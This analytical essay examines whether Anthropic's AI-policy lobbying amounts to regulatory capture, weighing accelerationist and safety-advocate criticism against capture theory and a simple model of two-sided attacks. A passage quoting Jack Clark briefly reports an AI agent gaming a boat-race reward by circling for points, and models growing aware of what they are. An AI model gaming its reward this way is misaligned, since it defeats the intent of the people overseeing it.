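# Anthropic under attack from accelerationists and safety advocates: what two-sided criticism shows about regulatory capture

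## The two accusations against Anthropic and the three readings of them

Anthropic is an American company that makes the Claude AI models. Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. The founders include Dario Amodei, its chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, and Jack Clark, who went on to lead its policy work. The company is a public benefit corporation, which legally commits it to a stated social purpose alongside profit. It sells some of the world's most capable AI systems and also asks governments to regulate such systems. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI,'* (Kahn, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion that May.

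Two groups of critics object to Anthropic's policy work, for opposite reasons. Accelerationists want AI built fast, with few rules specific to it. They include investors, some government officials and the effective accelerationism ("e/acc") movement. *Should we be afraid of AI?* (Ingram, 2025) describes e/acc members as wanting to press ahead because they expect very capable AI to solve humanity's problems. Accelerationists say that Anthropic spreads fear to win rules that protect it from rivals. Safety advocates, meaning here people and groups outside the AI companies who want binding rules against catastrophic AI risk, say that Anthropic asks for rules too weak to restrain it.

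Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation away from the public's interest and towards its own. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in much the same way, for cases where industry influence leads to policy that harms the public interest. Entry-barrier capture creates rules that burden rivals more than the firm that asked for them, as when a large firm lobbies for an expensive license that newcomers cannot afford. Corrosive capture weakens or blocks rules the firm would otherwise have to obey, as when it lobbies for a mild national law that cancels stricter state laws. Accelerationists accuse Anthropic of entry-barrier capture. The safety advocates' complaint about weak rules amounts to an accusation of corrosive capture, whether or not they use the word.

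### The October 2025 exchange

The accelerationist charge reached a wide audience through a quarrel over one essay. On October 13, 2025, Clark (2025) published "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" in issue 431 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. The essay was a speech he had given at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley. He began with a child who sees menacing shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark said, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He added that some people were spending a great deal of money to convince the public otherwise.

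Clark called himself an optimist about the technology's power. For a decade he had watched new abilities appear as developers applied more computation, and he saw no technical obstacle ahead. He was also "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems can pursue goals that differ from what their makers meant. He gave an example from 2016, when he and Amodei worked at OpenAI and published a recording of an AI agent playing a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, the agent had learned to drive in circles, hitting the same high-score barrel and setting itself on fire. Clark thought that a language model trained to be helpful posed the same problem. He also pointed out that AI tools had begun to write parts of the code for their own successors, and that tests of Anthropic's newest model showed more signs that it could tell what it was.

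His policy requests were modest compared with his imagery. He wanted AI companies to listen more to labor groups, social groups and religious leaders. He urged the public to "force us to share economic data" and to make companies monitor harm to mental health and to children, and publish what they know about misaligned systems. He did not propose licensing or name a bill. But he also said that a public crisis gives policymakers cover for more ambitious measures, and that a transparency regime should exist before the crisis comes. Readers who trust Anthropic will see this as prudence, while those who don't can see it as a plan to use fear.

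David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI and crypto czar", responded to Clark's essay on X. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Pietsch (2025) reported his words in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* the day after the essay appeared.

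Sacks made two separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. His claim about strategy concerns Anthropic's motive. His claim about the "frenzy" concerns effects, namely that Anthropic caused the wave of state bills and that the bills hurt startups. Clark had openly offered his fear as a reason for new rules, so that part of the charge was never in dispute. Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about whether the fear was a pretext and whom the rules would favor.

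Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that others joined in over the following week. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote of an "AI safety industrial complex" that was using its influence in California to make law for the whole country. Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture firm Greylock, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that Greylock had invested in it. He also included Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among the good guys, and contrasted them with unnamed labs whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist". Sacks answered by calling Hoffman the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against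 President Trump. Elon Musk, whose AI company Hoffman had not listed, endorsed Sacks in one word. No one in this part of the dispute addressed whether the rules Anthropic wanted would hurt startups.

Amodei's written reply did. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, published on October 21, never mentioned Sacks by name but took up his points:

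- On startups, Amodei cited SB 53, a California law that Anthropic had supported. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols for their most advanced models, and it exempts any company with annual gross revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that tens of thousands of startups were customers, so that damaging them "makes no sense for us".
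- On state laws, he said that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard and had backed the California bill because Congress was too slow. The company had opposed one proposal of the administration's allies, a ten-year ban on state AI laws with no federal rules in their place, and the Senate had voted that down 99 to 1.
- On relations with the administration, he listed a $200 million agreement with the Department of War, Claude at a price of $1 for federal agencies, and public praise for the president's AI Action Plan. He also quoted Vice President JD Vance with approval and denied that Claude was unusually biased in politics.

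The exemption is the best evidence in the statement because anyone can check it against the text of the law. Amodei put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at $7 billion, fourteen times the threshold. SB 53 therefore applied to Anthropic but not to small startups, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Sacks's charge. Other versions could still be true, because one exemption in one law cannot show what effect the other state bills had or who was behind them. The point about customers is weaker because it shows only that Anthropic wants startups that buy Claude to do well, not how it views startups that would build a competing model.

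### The capture charge before and after Sacks

The general charge predates Sacks. In 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, compared campaigners for AI regulation to the two groups that wanted alcohol banned in the United States. In Fortune's (2023) summary, the "Baptists" believed that drink was ruining the country, and the "Bootleggers" stood to get rich on illegal sales. Martin Casado, a partner at the same firm, told a Senate forum that December that calls for AI licensing would lead to rules that "incumbent behemoths will exploit" at the expense of startups. *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) names no company, and Andreessen was speaking of AI doomsayers as a class, so it would be a stretch to list these remarks as accusations against Anthropic in particular.

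In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", as Futurism reported. Two years later Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had carried out cyberattacks largely using AI, and Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," LeCun replied, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. He thought the aim was to shut out open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. By June 2026 he was accusing firms like Anthropic of lobbying "to essentially make open source illegal", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

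Open models also became central to Sacks's own case. In July 2026 Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, objected to calls to treat Chinese open models as the product of stolen intellectual property. According to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), he said American companies such as Thinking Machines and Cursor had further trained Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, on their own data. He argued that calling such models tainted would scare American developers away from them, and said Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition".

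In August the argument widened to include federal oversight. On a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said that, according to people he trusted, Amodei had predicted that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks repeated the accusation of regulatory capture and warned against "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval and that China would gain an advantage. He considered frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, "too powerful to centralize".

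Amodei replied on X, in an exchange Kahn reported, that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget, or models below a certain level of capability. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computing hardware, and he said he wanted rules that left room for open models. Kahn sided with Amodei and drew a comparison with restaurants in San Francisco. The city regulates them heavily, and chains cope with the rules more easily than family businesses do, yet it has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is a fair answer to the idea that regulation always kills competition, but a restaurant costs vastly less to open than a frontier AI company, so it is little help in predicting how many AI developers would survive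 a demanding approval process. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) argued that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that a complex certification process would require, while startups and open-source developers do not.

By the fall the charge had spread to people with different stakes. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, warned that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI were promoting risked creating an oligopoly. Lonsdale is an investor in Anthropic, and Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) noted that he remained proud to back it. Hoffman's firm also owned a piece of Anthropic, but Hoffman drew the opposite conclusion, so a financial stake does not by itself predict a person's position. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reported that some members of Congress suspected a power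 grab behind the safety talk; Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First Action, a pro-regulation political committee. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argued that the motive was financial, because Anthropic needs the industry to remain an oligopoly unless its own revenue keeps accelerating.

In October 2025 the alleged victims were startups burdened by state laws, and the $500 million revenue exemption directly answered that charge. By late 2026 the alleged victims were open models and anyone who would have to wait for a federal agency's approval. A revenue threshold answers that charge less completely, since a startup may depend on an open model that a much larger company released.

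### The safety advocates' charge

Safety advocates find the same proposals too mild. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, made this complaint about a draft federal bill by Anthropic that leaked in October 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he judged the bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because of how much state law it would have preempted, or overridden. He had already objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that a company that circulates such a text as its opening request will probably settle for less.

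Critics in the safety camp also accuse Anthropic of softening its own safety pledges as they became expensive to keep. One such pledge is the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which calls for stronger protections the more dangerous a model could be. For these critics, this is a reason to want legislation, since a company can't rewrite a statute the way it can its own policy.

The other accusation is that Anthropic is racing to build AI while warning about its dangers. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported a debate between two safety commentators in the week of Sacks's attack. Liron Shapira accepted that Anthropic's employees were genuinely worried but called the company's mission hypocritical. He accused it of "tractability washing", meaning that it made the safety problem look manageable, because if the worried people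 are building AI, it seems acceptable for anybody to build it. Rob Miles was more sympathetic and thought Anthropic well placed to work on safety, but he wanted it to tell governments that "it would be better if none of us were progressing towards" superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Some critics say that before founding Anthropic, Amodei and his colleagues sped up the race they now warn about, when he co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3.

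Amodei's public statements have since moved some way towards Miles's position. In September 2026 he said that slowing down by "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for safety research, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). Because Anthropic went on releasing stronger models, his statement also strengthens the safety advocates' complaint about his conduct.

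The racing complaint is not strictly an accusation of capture, because it could be true even if every rule Anthropic had supported were excellent. Critics from more than one camp make it. LeCun, who thinks the warnings are overblown, has also accused Amodei of intellectual dishonesty for pursuing the technology he warns about, The Decoder reported. Shapira and LeCun agree that Anthropic's warnings are inconsistent with its business, but they disagree about which of the two it should give up.

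### Three ways to read the attacks

Anthropic and its defenders can point to the attacks from both sides as a sign of good faith. On the sincere-middle reading, the company honestly holds a position between the two camps, and each camp attacks it for not being closer to its own. Albergotti, a technology editor experienced in judging corporate talk, concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Shapira's concession that the worry inside Anthropic is real counts for more than Hoffman's praise, because Shapira is an opponent with nothing to gain by it. But he conceded only that the worry is sincere, and people can sincerely believe in a danger and still choose their policy proposals partly for business reasons.

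That possibility is central to the positioning reading, in which Anthropic chose a place between the camps for commercial or political gain. Doescher's argument about oligopoly is a version of this reading. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway*, noted that the company was the odd one out in nearly every dispute over AI policy and also the most valuable startup in the world, which seems to fit. But customer demand is another obvious explanation for that success. Kahn attributed the growth in revenue partly to demand for Anthropic's coding tools.

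On the baseline reading, the two sides attack Anthropic because they judge it against different standards, so their attacks reveal little about why it acts as it does. A critic's standard, or baseline, might be no new rules at all, the behavior of rival firms, Anthropic's own promises, or what the risk requires. SB 53, for example, makes large developers publish their safety protocols. This is a burden compared with no new rules, but a small requirement compared with what a catastrophic risk might call for. Both descriptions are accurate, whatever Anthropic's motives.

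Mowshowitz came close to stating the baseline reading when he wrote that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still insufficient, and that a person's view of Anthropic depends on "what you think would be sufficient". Amodei gave his own version in August 2026. He wrote that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as leading to capture, while people outside that circle tend to see it as a check on corporate power, and he thought both views were oversimplified. His observation may be right, though it is convenient for him because it turns an accusation against his company into a difference of outlook. The two camps' standards are not opposed on every point, since people from both signed a common statement in November 2026.

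The baseline reading is about Anthropic's critics, so accepting it does not settle whether the sincere-middle or the positioning reading is right about Anthropic's motives. Someone who wants no new AI rules will object to SB 53 whether Anthropic backed it from conviction or from calculation.

The two readings of motive can also overlap. Andreessen's comparison assigned belief to the Baptists and profit to the Bootleggers, but one company can have both motives. Anthropic's leaders may sincerely fear the risks they describe and also know that a reputation for caution attracts customers, recruits and allies in government. The readings predict different behavior only if the position stops benefiting the company. Anthropic would then keep it even at a loss if it acted from conviction, but drop it if it acted for advantage.

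## What capture theory counts as evidence, and whether both charges can be true

Accelerationists and safety advocates both say that Anthropic gets something from government that it should not. Judging either charge requires some idea of what capture is and what would prove it, and scholars have argued over those two questions for more than half a century. Their work explains well why a company might want regulation, but it sets a standard of proof that neither camp has yet met.

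### Why a company might ask for regulation

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He started from the government's power to compel, which no company has. An industry with political influence could ask for cash, but a subsidy attracts new firms that each take a share. A rule that keeps new firms out avoids this problem. Stigler's example was the quota on imported oil, which cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy could have given the industry the same benefit for half as much, but the existing refiners would have had to share it with every newcomer. He also cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start since Congress created the board in 1938.

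An industry can also use rules against a substitute for its product. By the early 1930s trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads, and every state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck only 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but 14,000 pounds if it served just one. Stigler compared the states and found looser limits where farmers had more trucks, where the roads were better and where the average rail haul was longer, since trucks were a weaker threat over long distances. Accelerationists who say that Anthropic wants to shut out open models are accusing it of the same tactic.

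Stigler's evidence has a weakness that most accusations of capture share. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that thinly populated states may have had both longer rail hauls and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger. A legislature that cared only about safety could therefore have produced the same pattern.

Stigler's theory also somewhat weakens Anthropic's best defense, the exemption for small companies. He noticed that small firms usually benefit from the rules an industry obtains, because their political influence is greater than their share of the market. The oil quotas let the smallest refineries import 11.4% of their daily needs, but the largest only 3.8%. An exemption is therefore good evidence about whom a rule hurts, but it does little to show whether an industry obtained the rule for itself.

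Stigler focused mostly on whole industries. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained why a single firm might want a rule that costs it money too. They modeled a dominant firm and its small competitors. When the small firms' costs go up, they produce less, and the market price rises. The dominant firm gains, even if it sells no more than before, as long as the price rises by more than its own average cost. If a rule adds $1 to the dominant firm's cost per unit and $2 to the price, the firm earns an extra $1 per unit. Unlike a price war, this strategy doesn't require a period of losses, and it can be profitable even if every rival stays in business.

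Salop and Scheffman took one of their examples from *Pennington*, an antitrust case. A wage agreement covering a whole industry raised every firm's costs, but it hurt the small firms more because they relied on labor where the dominant firms used machinery. Government rules can have the same effect. Salop and Scheffman noted that a mandatory product standard may shut out rivals while being "virtually costless to the predator".

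Safety rules for AI fit this model imperfectly. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the traditional theory is about variable costs, which grow with each unit a firm sells. Writing a safety protocol or hiring a compliance team is mostly a fixed cost, about the same for a thousand customers as for a million, so it gives a small developer no reason to charge more for the next unit. But Salop and Scheffman also allowed for cases in which higher average costs drive some firms out and deter others from entering. If the cost of safety rules protects Anthropic, the evidence should therefore be in companies that closed or never started.

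Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) introduced the comparison that Andreessen later applied to AI. In 1976 Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed proposed federal regulations and hoped to teach the regulators some economics. He was surprised that many of them already knew quite a bit, and more surprised that people in the regulated industries sometimes feared he would get rid of costly rules. He explained this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. These laws please both Baptists and bootleggers, because the bootleggers' legal competitors have to close for the day. Yandle thought such arrangements worked best where there was a serious public concern to address, so the Baptists' sincerity helps the bootleggers.

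The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that technology companies that call for regulation can "convert public fears into private moats". It describes AI as especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources and regulators know less than the companies do. These are reasons to suspect any large AI company that asks for rules, but they cannot show that a particular company did anything wrong.

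### What would prove capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complained that scholars and commentators had become far too quick to diagnose capture. Every regulation shifts money from some people to others, so finding winners proves little. Finding a motive also proves little, just as a son's quarrel with his father days before the father's murder makes him a suspect but isn't enough to convict him.

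Moss and Carpenter describe a mistaken diagnosis of capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. This suited the existing stations, and later writers assumed that the stations had quietly arranged it. *Conclusion*, the final chapter of their book, reports that a closer look turned up no evidence of improper pressure by the stations. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision.

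Carpenter and Moss count a shift towards an industry's interests as capture only if it is consistent or repeated and the industry brought it about by its own intent and action. Someone who alleges capture should therefore supply three things:

- a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one that evidence or argument could overturn;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
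- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The same test applies to entry-barrier capture and to corrosive capture. Carpenter and Moss distinguished the two because older writers had concentrated on the first. They think the second is probably more common now, since most firms that face health, safety or environmental rules would like fewer of them. One of their examples is preemption in the 1990s and early 2000s, when two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the banks they supervised.

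AI companies often push for weaker regulation too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes their pleas for regulatory relief in exchange for voluntary cooperation, and the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly about weak or missing AI rules. Corrosive capture is therefore the charge more likely to be true before considering Anthropic's own conduct. But Anthropic is not a typical case, because it publicly asks for regulation.

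Accelerationists define the public interest as fast progress, many competitors and models that anyone can build on, while safety advocates define it above all as a low chance of catastrophe. Either view could be made open to refutation, but the critics would have to give more detail than they usually do. Accelerationists would have to say how much added safety would justify the loss of a competitor, and safety advocates how much restraint would be enough.

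Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggested avoiding such disputes by using the laws Congress has passed as the measure of the public interest. That works when an agency departs from its statute, but it helps little with Anthropic, which is trying to influence how the statute will be written.

The second step requires an actual change in policy. To show one, accelerationists would need to identify startups or open-model developers that gave up because of a rule Anthropic backed, and show that the public lost more from their absence than it gained from the rule. Sacks's warning about queues for approval is a prediction, so it doesn't show that this has happened.

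Safety advocates have better evidence because they can compare a proposed federal text with the state laws it would override. But a draft bill has not changed any law, and the advocates would also have to show that a stronger law would have passed if Anthropic had stayed out of the debate. Their case is harder still if Carpenter and Moss are right that deregulation through elected politicians is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency, which can weaken rules without voters' approval.

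Action is the easiest to establish, since Anthropic lobbies openly and has proposed legislative language. Intent is much harder. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, an industry must "actively and knowingly" push regulation away from the public interest, so a company that honestly believed in its proposals would not be guilty of capture, even if the rules did harm and the company profited from them. If the sincere-middle reading is true, Anthropic is not guilty of capture in this strict sense, though it could still be guilty of bad judgment.

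Public statements are unlikely to settle the matter, because a sincere company and a calculating one would say much the same. Internal documents might, if they showed that staff chose a clause for its effect on competitors, or gave up a safeguard because it would be expensive for Anthropic, even though they thought it necessary. Neither camp has produced such documents. A company that has convinced itself of a convenient belief would be hard to classify even with access to its files, and Carpenter and Moss accept that their demanding standard may miss some real cases.

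They also distinguish weak capture from strong. In the simplest version, capture is weak if a regulation's benefits to the public exceed its costs plus the loss that capture causes, because the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Capture is strong if the benefits are smaller than that total, and the public would then do better to abolish the regulation or replace it.

This sum helps explain why the camps don't answer each other's arguments. A person who thinks catastrophic AI risk is negligible puts *B* near zero. Almost any costly rule then fails because of *K* alone, and would fail just as badly if Anthropic had never lobbied for it. A person who thinks the risk is enormous expects great benefits from a strict rule, so every concession to industry looks like a huge *C*. Mowshowitz's verdict on Anthropic's draft bill puts it close to the dividing line, though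 he was comparing it with existing state laws, a more demanding baseline than no rules.

### How one rule can fit both charges

The charges of too much regulation and too little can both be true, because a rule can be strict enough to burden a company's rivals and still too weak to restrain the company itself. Yandle's Sunday closing law is an example. It shuts the bars but doesn't restrain the bootlegger, so a bar owner could fairly call it oppressive even if a Baptist who noticed the bootlegger's trade fairly thought it too weak.

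Compliance costs can produce the same result. Suppose a law requires every AI developer with annual revenue above $500 million to spend $10 million a year on safety paperwork, regardless of size. The $10 million figure is invented for illustration.

| Developer's annual revenue | Compliance cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | 0.1% |
| $600 million | $10 million | about 1.7% |
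| $400 million | none | 0% |

The $600 million company gives up almost seventeen times as large a share of its revenue as the $10 billion company. The rule slightly protects the largest firm from companies that have grown big enough to challenge it. It doesn't protect the largest firm from small startups, which pay nothing, and it helps those startups compete with mid-sized companies. If the rule harms anyone, it harms the mid-sized challenger, whereas accelerationists usually talk about harm to small startups.

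Meanwhile, the rule hardly changes the biggest developer's behavior. No one will delay a model over a tenth of a percent of revenue, and paperwork does not make a dangerous model safe unless somebody has the power to act on what it reveals. The burden also shrinks as a company grows. At the annual rate of $7 billion that Amodei reported in October 2025, $10 million would have been about 0.14% of Anthropic's revenue. At the $65 billion reported the following August, it would have been about 0.015% under the same law. Penalties also weaken as revenue grows. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and at the later rate Anthropic took in that much roughly every eight minutes.

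Some evidence suggests that regulation in general burdens mid-sized companies most. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, by Trebbi and Zhang, used data on workers' tasks to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on complying with regulations. The share was highest at firms with around 500 employees, about 47% above that of the smallest firms. An earlier version of the study put mid-sized firms' costs nearly 40% above those of both small and large firms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*. The average firm's compliance spending was modest, at between 1.3% and 3.3% of its wage bill, according to the researchers' 2024 research brief for the Cato Institute. These results cover American business as a whole, so they make the example plausible but don't show that AI laws work this way.

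A single feature can make a rule fit both descriptions. Suppose a law makes developers publish their safety protocols, and Anthropic already publishes its own. The law then costs Anthropic almost nothing, while a competitor with no protocol has to develop one. This would fit Salop and Scheffman's account of a product standard that is cheap for one firm and expensive for its rivals. A safety advocate would object that the law asks Anthropic only for what it was already doing. Such a law can still be worth having, because it stops a company from quietly abandoning a practice that used to be voluntary.

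Some versions of the two charges contradict each other. If a federal agency made each new frontier model wait a year for approval, the rule would delay Anthropic's models too, and nobody could reasonably say that it left Anthropic unrestrained. The accelerationists' charge that a rule causes long delays and the safety advocates' charge that it has no real effect therefore cannot both be true of the same rule.

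The two charges can be compatible without either being true. The $10 million rule would have the same effects if a legislature had written it without speaking to an AI company. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays real cases of this kind from Sam Peltzman, an economist who developed Stigler's theory. Established drug companies can handle the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective much better than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, intended to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the business. Both sets of rules favored large firms, but they may have benefited the public on balance.

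### Large rivals, open models and future entrants

Few of Anthropic's competitors today resemble the $600 million firm in the example. Its main rivals are giants such as Google and OpenAI, for which $10 million is as trivial as it is for Anthropic. If large competitors bear most of a rule's cost and startups bear almost none, it is hard to see what Anthropic gains. Salop and Scheffman showed that a cost falling equally on everyone can raise a whole industry's profits, but one case they identified requires the cost of producing an extra unit to rise by more than the average cost. A fixed compliance cost doesn't meet that condition, because it raises the average cost without changing the cost of an extra unit.

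The cost of building frontier models strengthens this objection. An earlier text of New York's RAISE Act, a state law similar to SB 53, defined large developers as companies spending at least $100 million on computing, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). For such a company, $10 million is at most a tenth of what it spends on computing, so it can probably afford the paperwork.

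This is a good answer to the entry-barrier charge when the law in question is a disclosure law with a high revenue threshold. It is less convincing for open-weight developers, which publish their models' parameters, because what a law requires may matter to them rather than how much compliance costs. Anthropic runs Claude on computers it controls or rents, so it can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw a model. An open-weight developer can do none of this with the copies other people hold. It therefore could not comply with a law that required such control after release, even though Anthropic could do so at little cost.

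A duty to publish safety protocols creates no such problem, since open-weight developers can publish them too. So the accusation depends on which duties Anthropic has asked for. Even if a proposal did shut out open models, the motive behind it would be uncertain. A regulator worried about catastrophe has an honest reason to treat a model differently if it can't be recalled, just as a state may have had an honest reason to keep heavy trucks off its roads.

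A snapshot of today's market also leaves out future entrants. A revenue threshold exempts a company while it is small and applies once it becomes a serious competitor. In the example, the full $10 million applies once revenue passes $500 million, when it equals 2% of sales. Real thresholds can also change. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that a state agency must review SB 53's definitions every year, and that some of the law's provisions already cover frontier developers of any size. The review could narrow the law as easily as widen it, but a founder cannot count on today's exemption lasting.

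A cost of 2% of revenue would hardly make a well-funded challenger quit, but waiting for approval could be far more damaging. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a scheme for approving frontier models before release, acknowledges that approval systems can favor "larger, older producers" even without capture. Firms that have brought many products to a regulator tend to get quicker decisions and face lighter demands for evidence. An established developer can also keep selling its approved models while it waits for a decision on the next one, whereas a new company with a single model would have nothing to sell until the regulator approved it.

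## What complaints from two opposed critics can show in principle

Because regulatory capture is hard to prove, people may take a shortcut and reason that if one camp thinks Anthropic wants too much regulation and the other thinks it wants too little, it may want about the right amount.

Journalists often defend their work by saying that the right and the left both attack them, so they "must be doing something right". Media Matters' *Generic Reporter* (2010) said this was the excuse reporters gave most often when the group, a liberal monitor of the American press, questioned their work. The post objected that the excuse assumes the attacks can't be valid. Poynter's *Playing it down the middle* quoted Margaret Sullivan, then a columnist at the Washington Post, who wrote that if everybody is angry, "it may just mean you're getting everything wrong".

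Both sides of the Brexit debate accused the BBC of favoring the other. Paul Bernal, a legal scholar at the University of East Anglia, called it a logical fallacy to treat this as evidence that the BBC was impartial. It seemed to him that the BBC had let accuracy slip to appear impartial. A broadcaster that let false claims from both sides pass would draw justified complaints from both.

The middle-ground fallacy is to assume that the truth lies between two positions because they are opposed. If one engineer says a bridge can carry 10 tons and another says 40, a truck driver should not conclude that it can carry 25. Averaging makes sense when two people have measured the same thing and made random errors, because the errors partly cancel. Accelerationists and safety advocates disagree about risks and values, so the average of their demands may not be good policy.

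The middle also depends on who joins the argument. If a group that wants to ban frontier AI becomes prominent, the midpoint moves towards stricter rules, though the technology hasn't changed. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014) make a similar point about news in *Media Bias in the Marketplace*. One outlet can be to the right of another, but placing an outlet left or right of center is meaningful only in special cases. They write that a newspaper that endorses left-wing and right-wing candidates equally often "has no special normative status".

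Whether Anthropic is honest is a separate question from whether its policy is right. It could sincerely hold a mistaken position, or adopt a correct one for commercial reasons. So even if the attacks can't show that the policy is right, they might still be evidence about Anthropic's motives.

### A simple model of attacks from both sides

Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how strict a company wants AI regulation to be, where 0 means no rules specific to AI and 10 means a ban on frontier development. Accelerationists want 1 and safety advocates want 9. Each camp attacks any company more than 2 points from its position. Accelerationists therefore attack every company above 3 and safety advocates attack every company below 7, so both camps attack any company between 3 and 7.

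Someone who knew only that both camps attacked a company could rule out six tenths of the scale as its position. But the attacks look the same whether the company is at 3.5, 5 or 6.5, so they don't show that it is at 5. They also don't show whether its position is a good one. Every company that both camps attack is too lax if the danger calls for a strictness of 8, and too strict if it calls for 2.

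The model does not include motive. One company might choose position 5 out of conviction and another after surveying its customers, but both would face identical attacks because the critics respond only to the position. This is the simplest form of the baseline reading.

More generally, if the camps want *a* and *b*, with *b* the stricter, and each tolerates a gap of *t*, both attack any position between *a* + *t* and *b* − *t*. That range is *b* − *a* − 2*t* points wide, or 9 − 1 − 4 = 4 here. It disappears if the camps are close together or tolerant enough. Attacks from both sides therefore partly reflect how far apart the critics are.

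A company can start to face attacks from both sides without changing its position. Suppose the company is at 5 and the safety advocates want 6. The accelerationists attack it, but the advocates are just 1 point away and leave it alone. Then new evidence of danger persuades the advocates to want 9. The gap grows to 4 points, and they attack too.

| Company's position | Who attacks if advocates want 6 | Who attacks if advocates want 9 |
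|---|---|---|
| 2 | Advocates | Advocates |
| 3.5 | Both camps | Both camps |
| 5 | Accelerationists | Both camps |
| 6.5 | Accelerationists | Both camps |
| 7.5 | Accelerationists | Accelerationists |

A company that backed down could produce the same change. If it moved from 7.5 to 6.5 while the advocates still wanted 9, they would begin to attack it too. Without a dated record of what the company and the advocates had each asked for, someone who saw only the attacks couldn't tell whether the company had backed down or the advocates had become more demanding.

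Real policy positions also don't fit on one line. A company might want very strict rules, say a 9, for anyone who releases an open model, and very light ones, say a 1, for models that it runs itself. Accelerationists would attack the first demand and safety advocates the second. The company would average 5, but neither position would be moderate. A company attempting both entry-barrier capture and corrosive capture might take these positions. Attacks from both sides therefore don't even guarantee that their target is in the middle.

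### How much the attacks should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far an observation should change someone's mind. It starts from the odds that they gave a hypothesis beforehand and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability if sincere ÷ probability if strategic)

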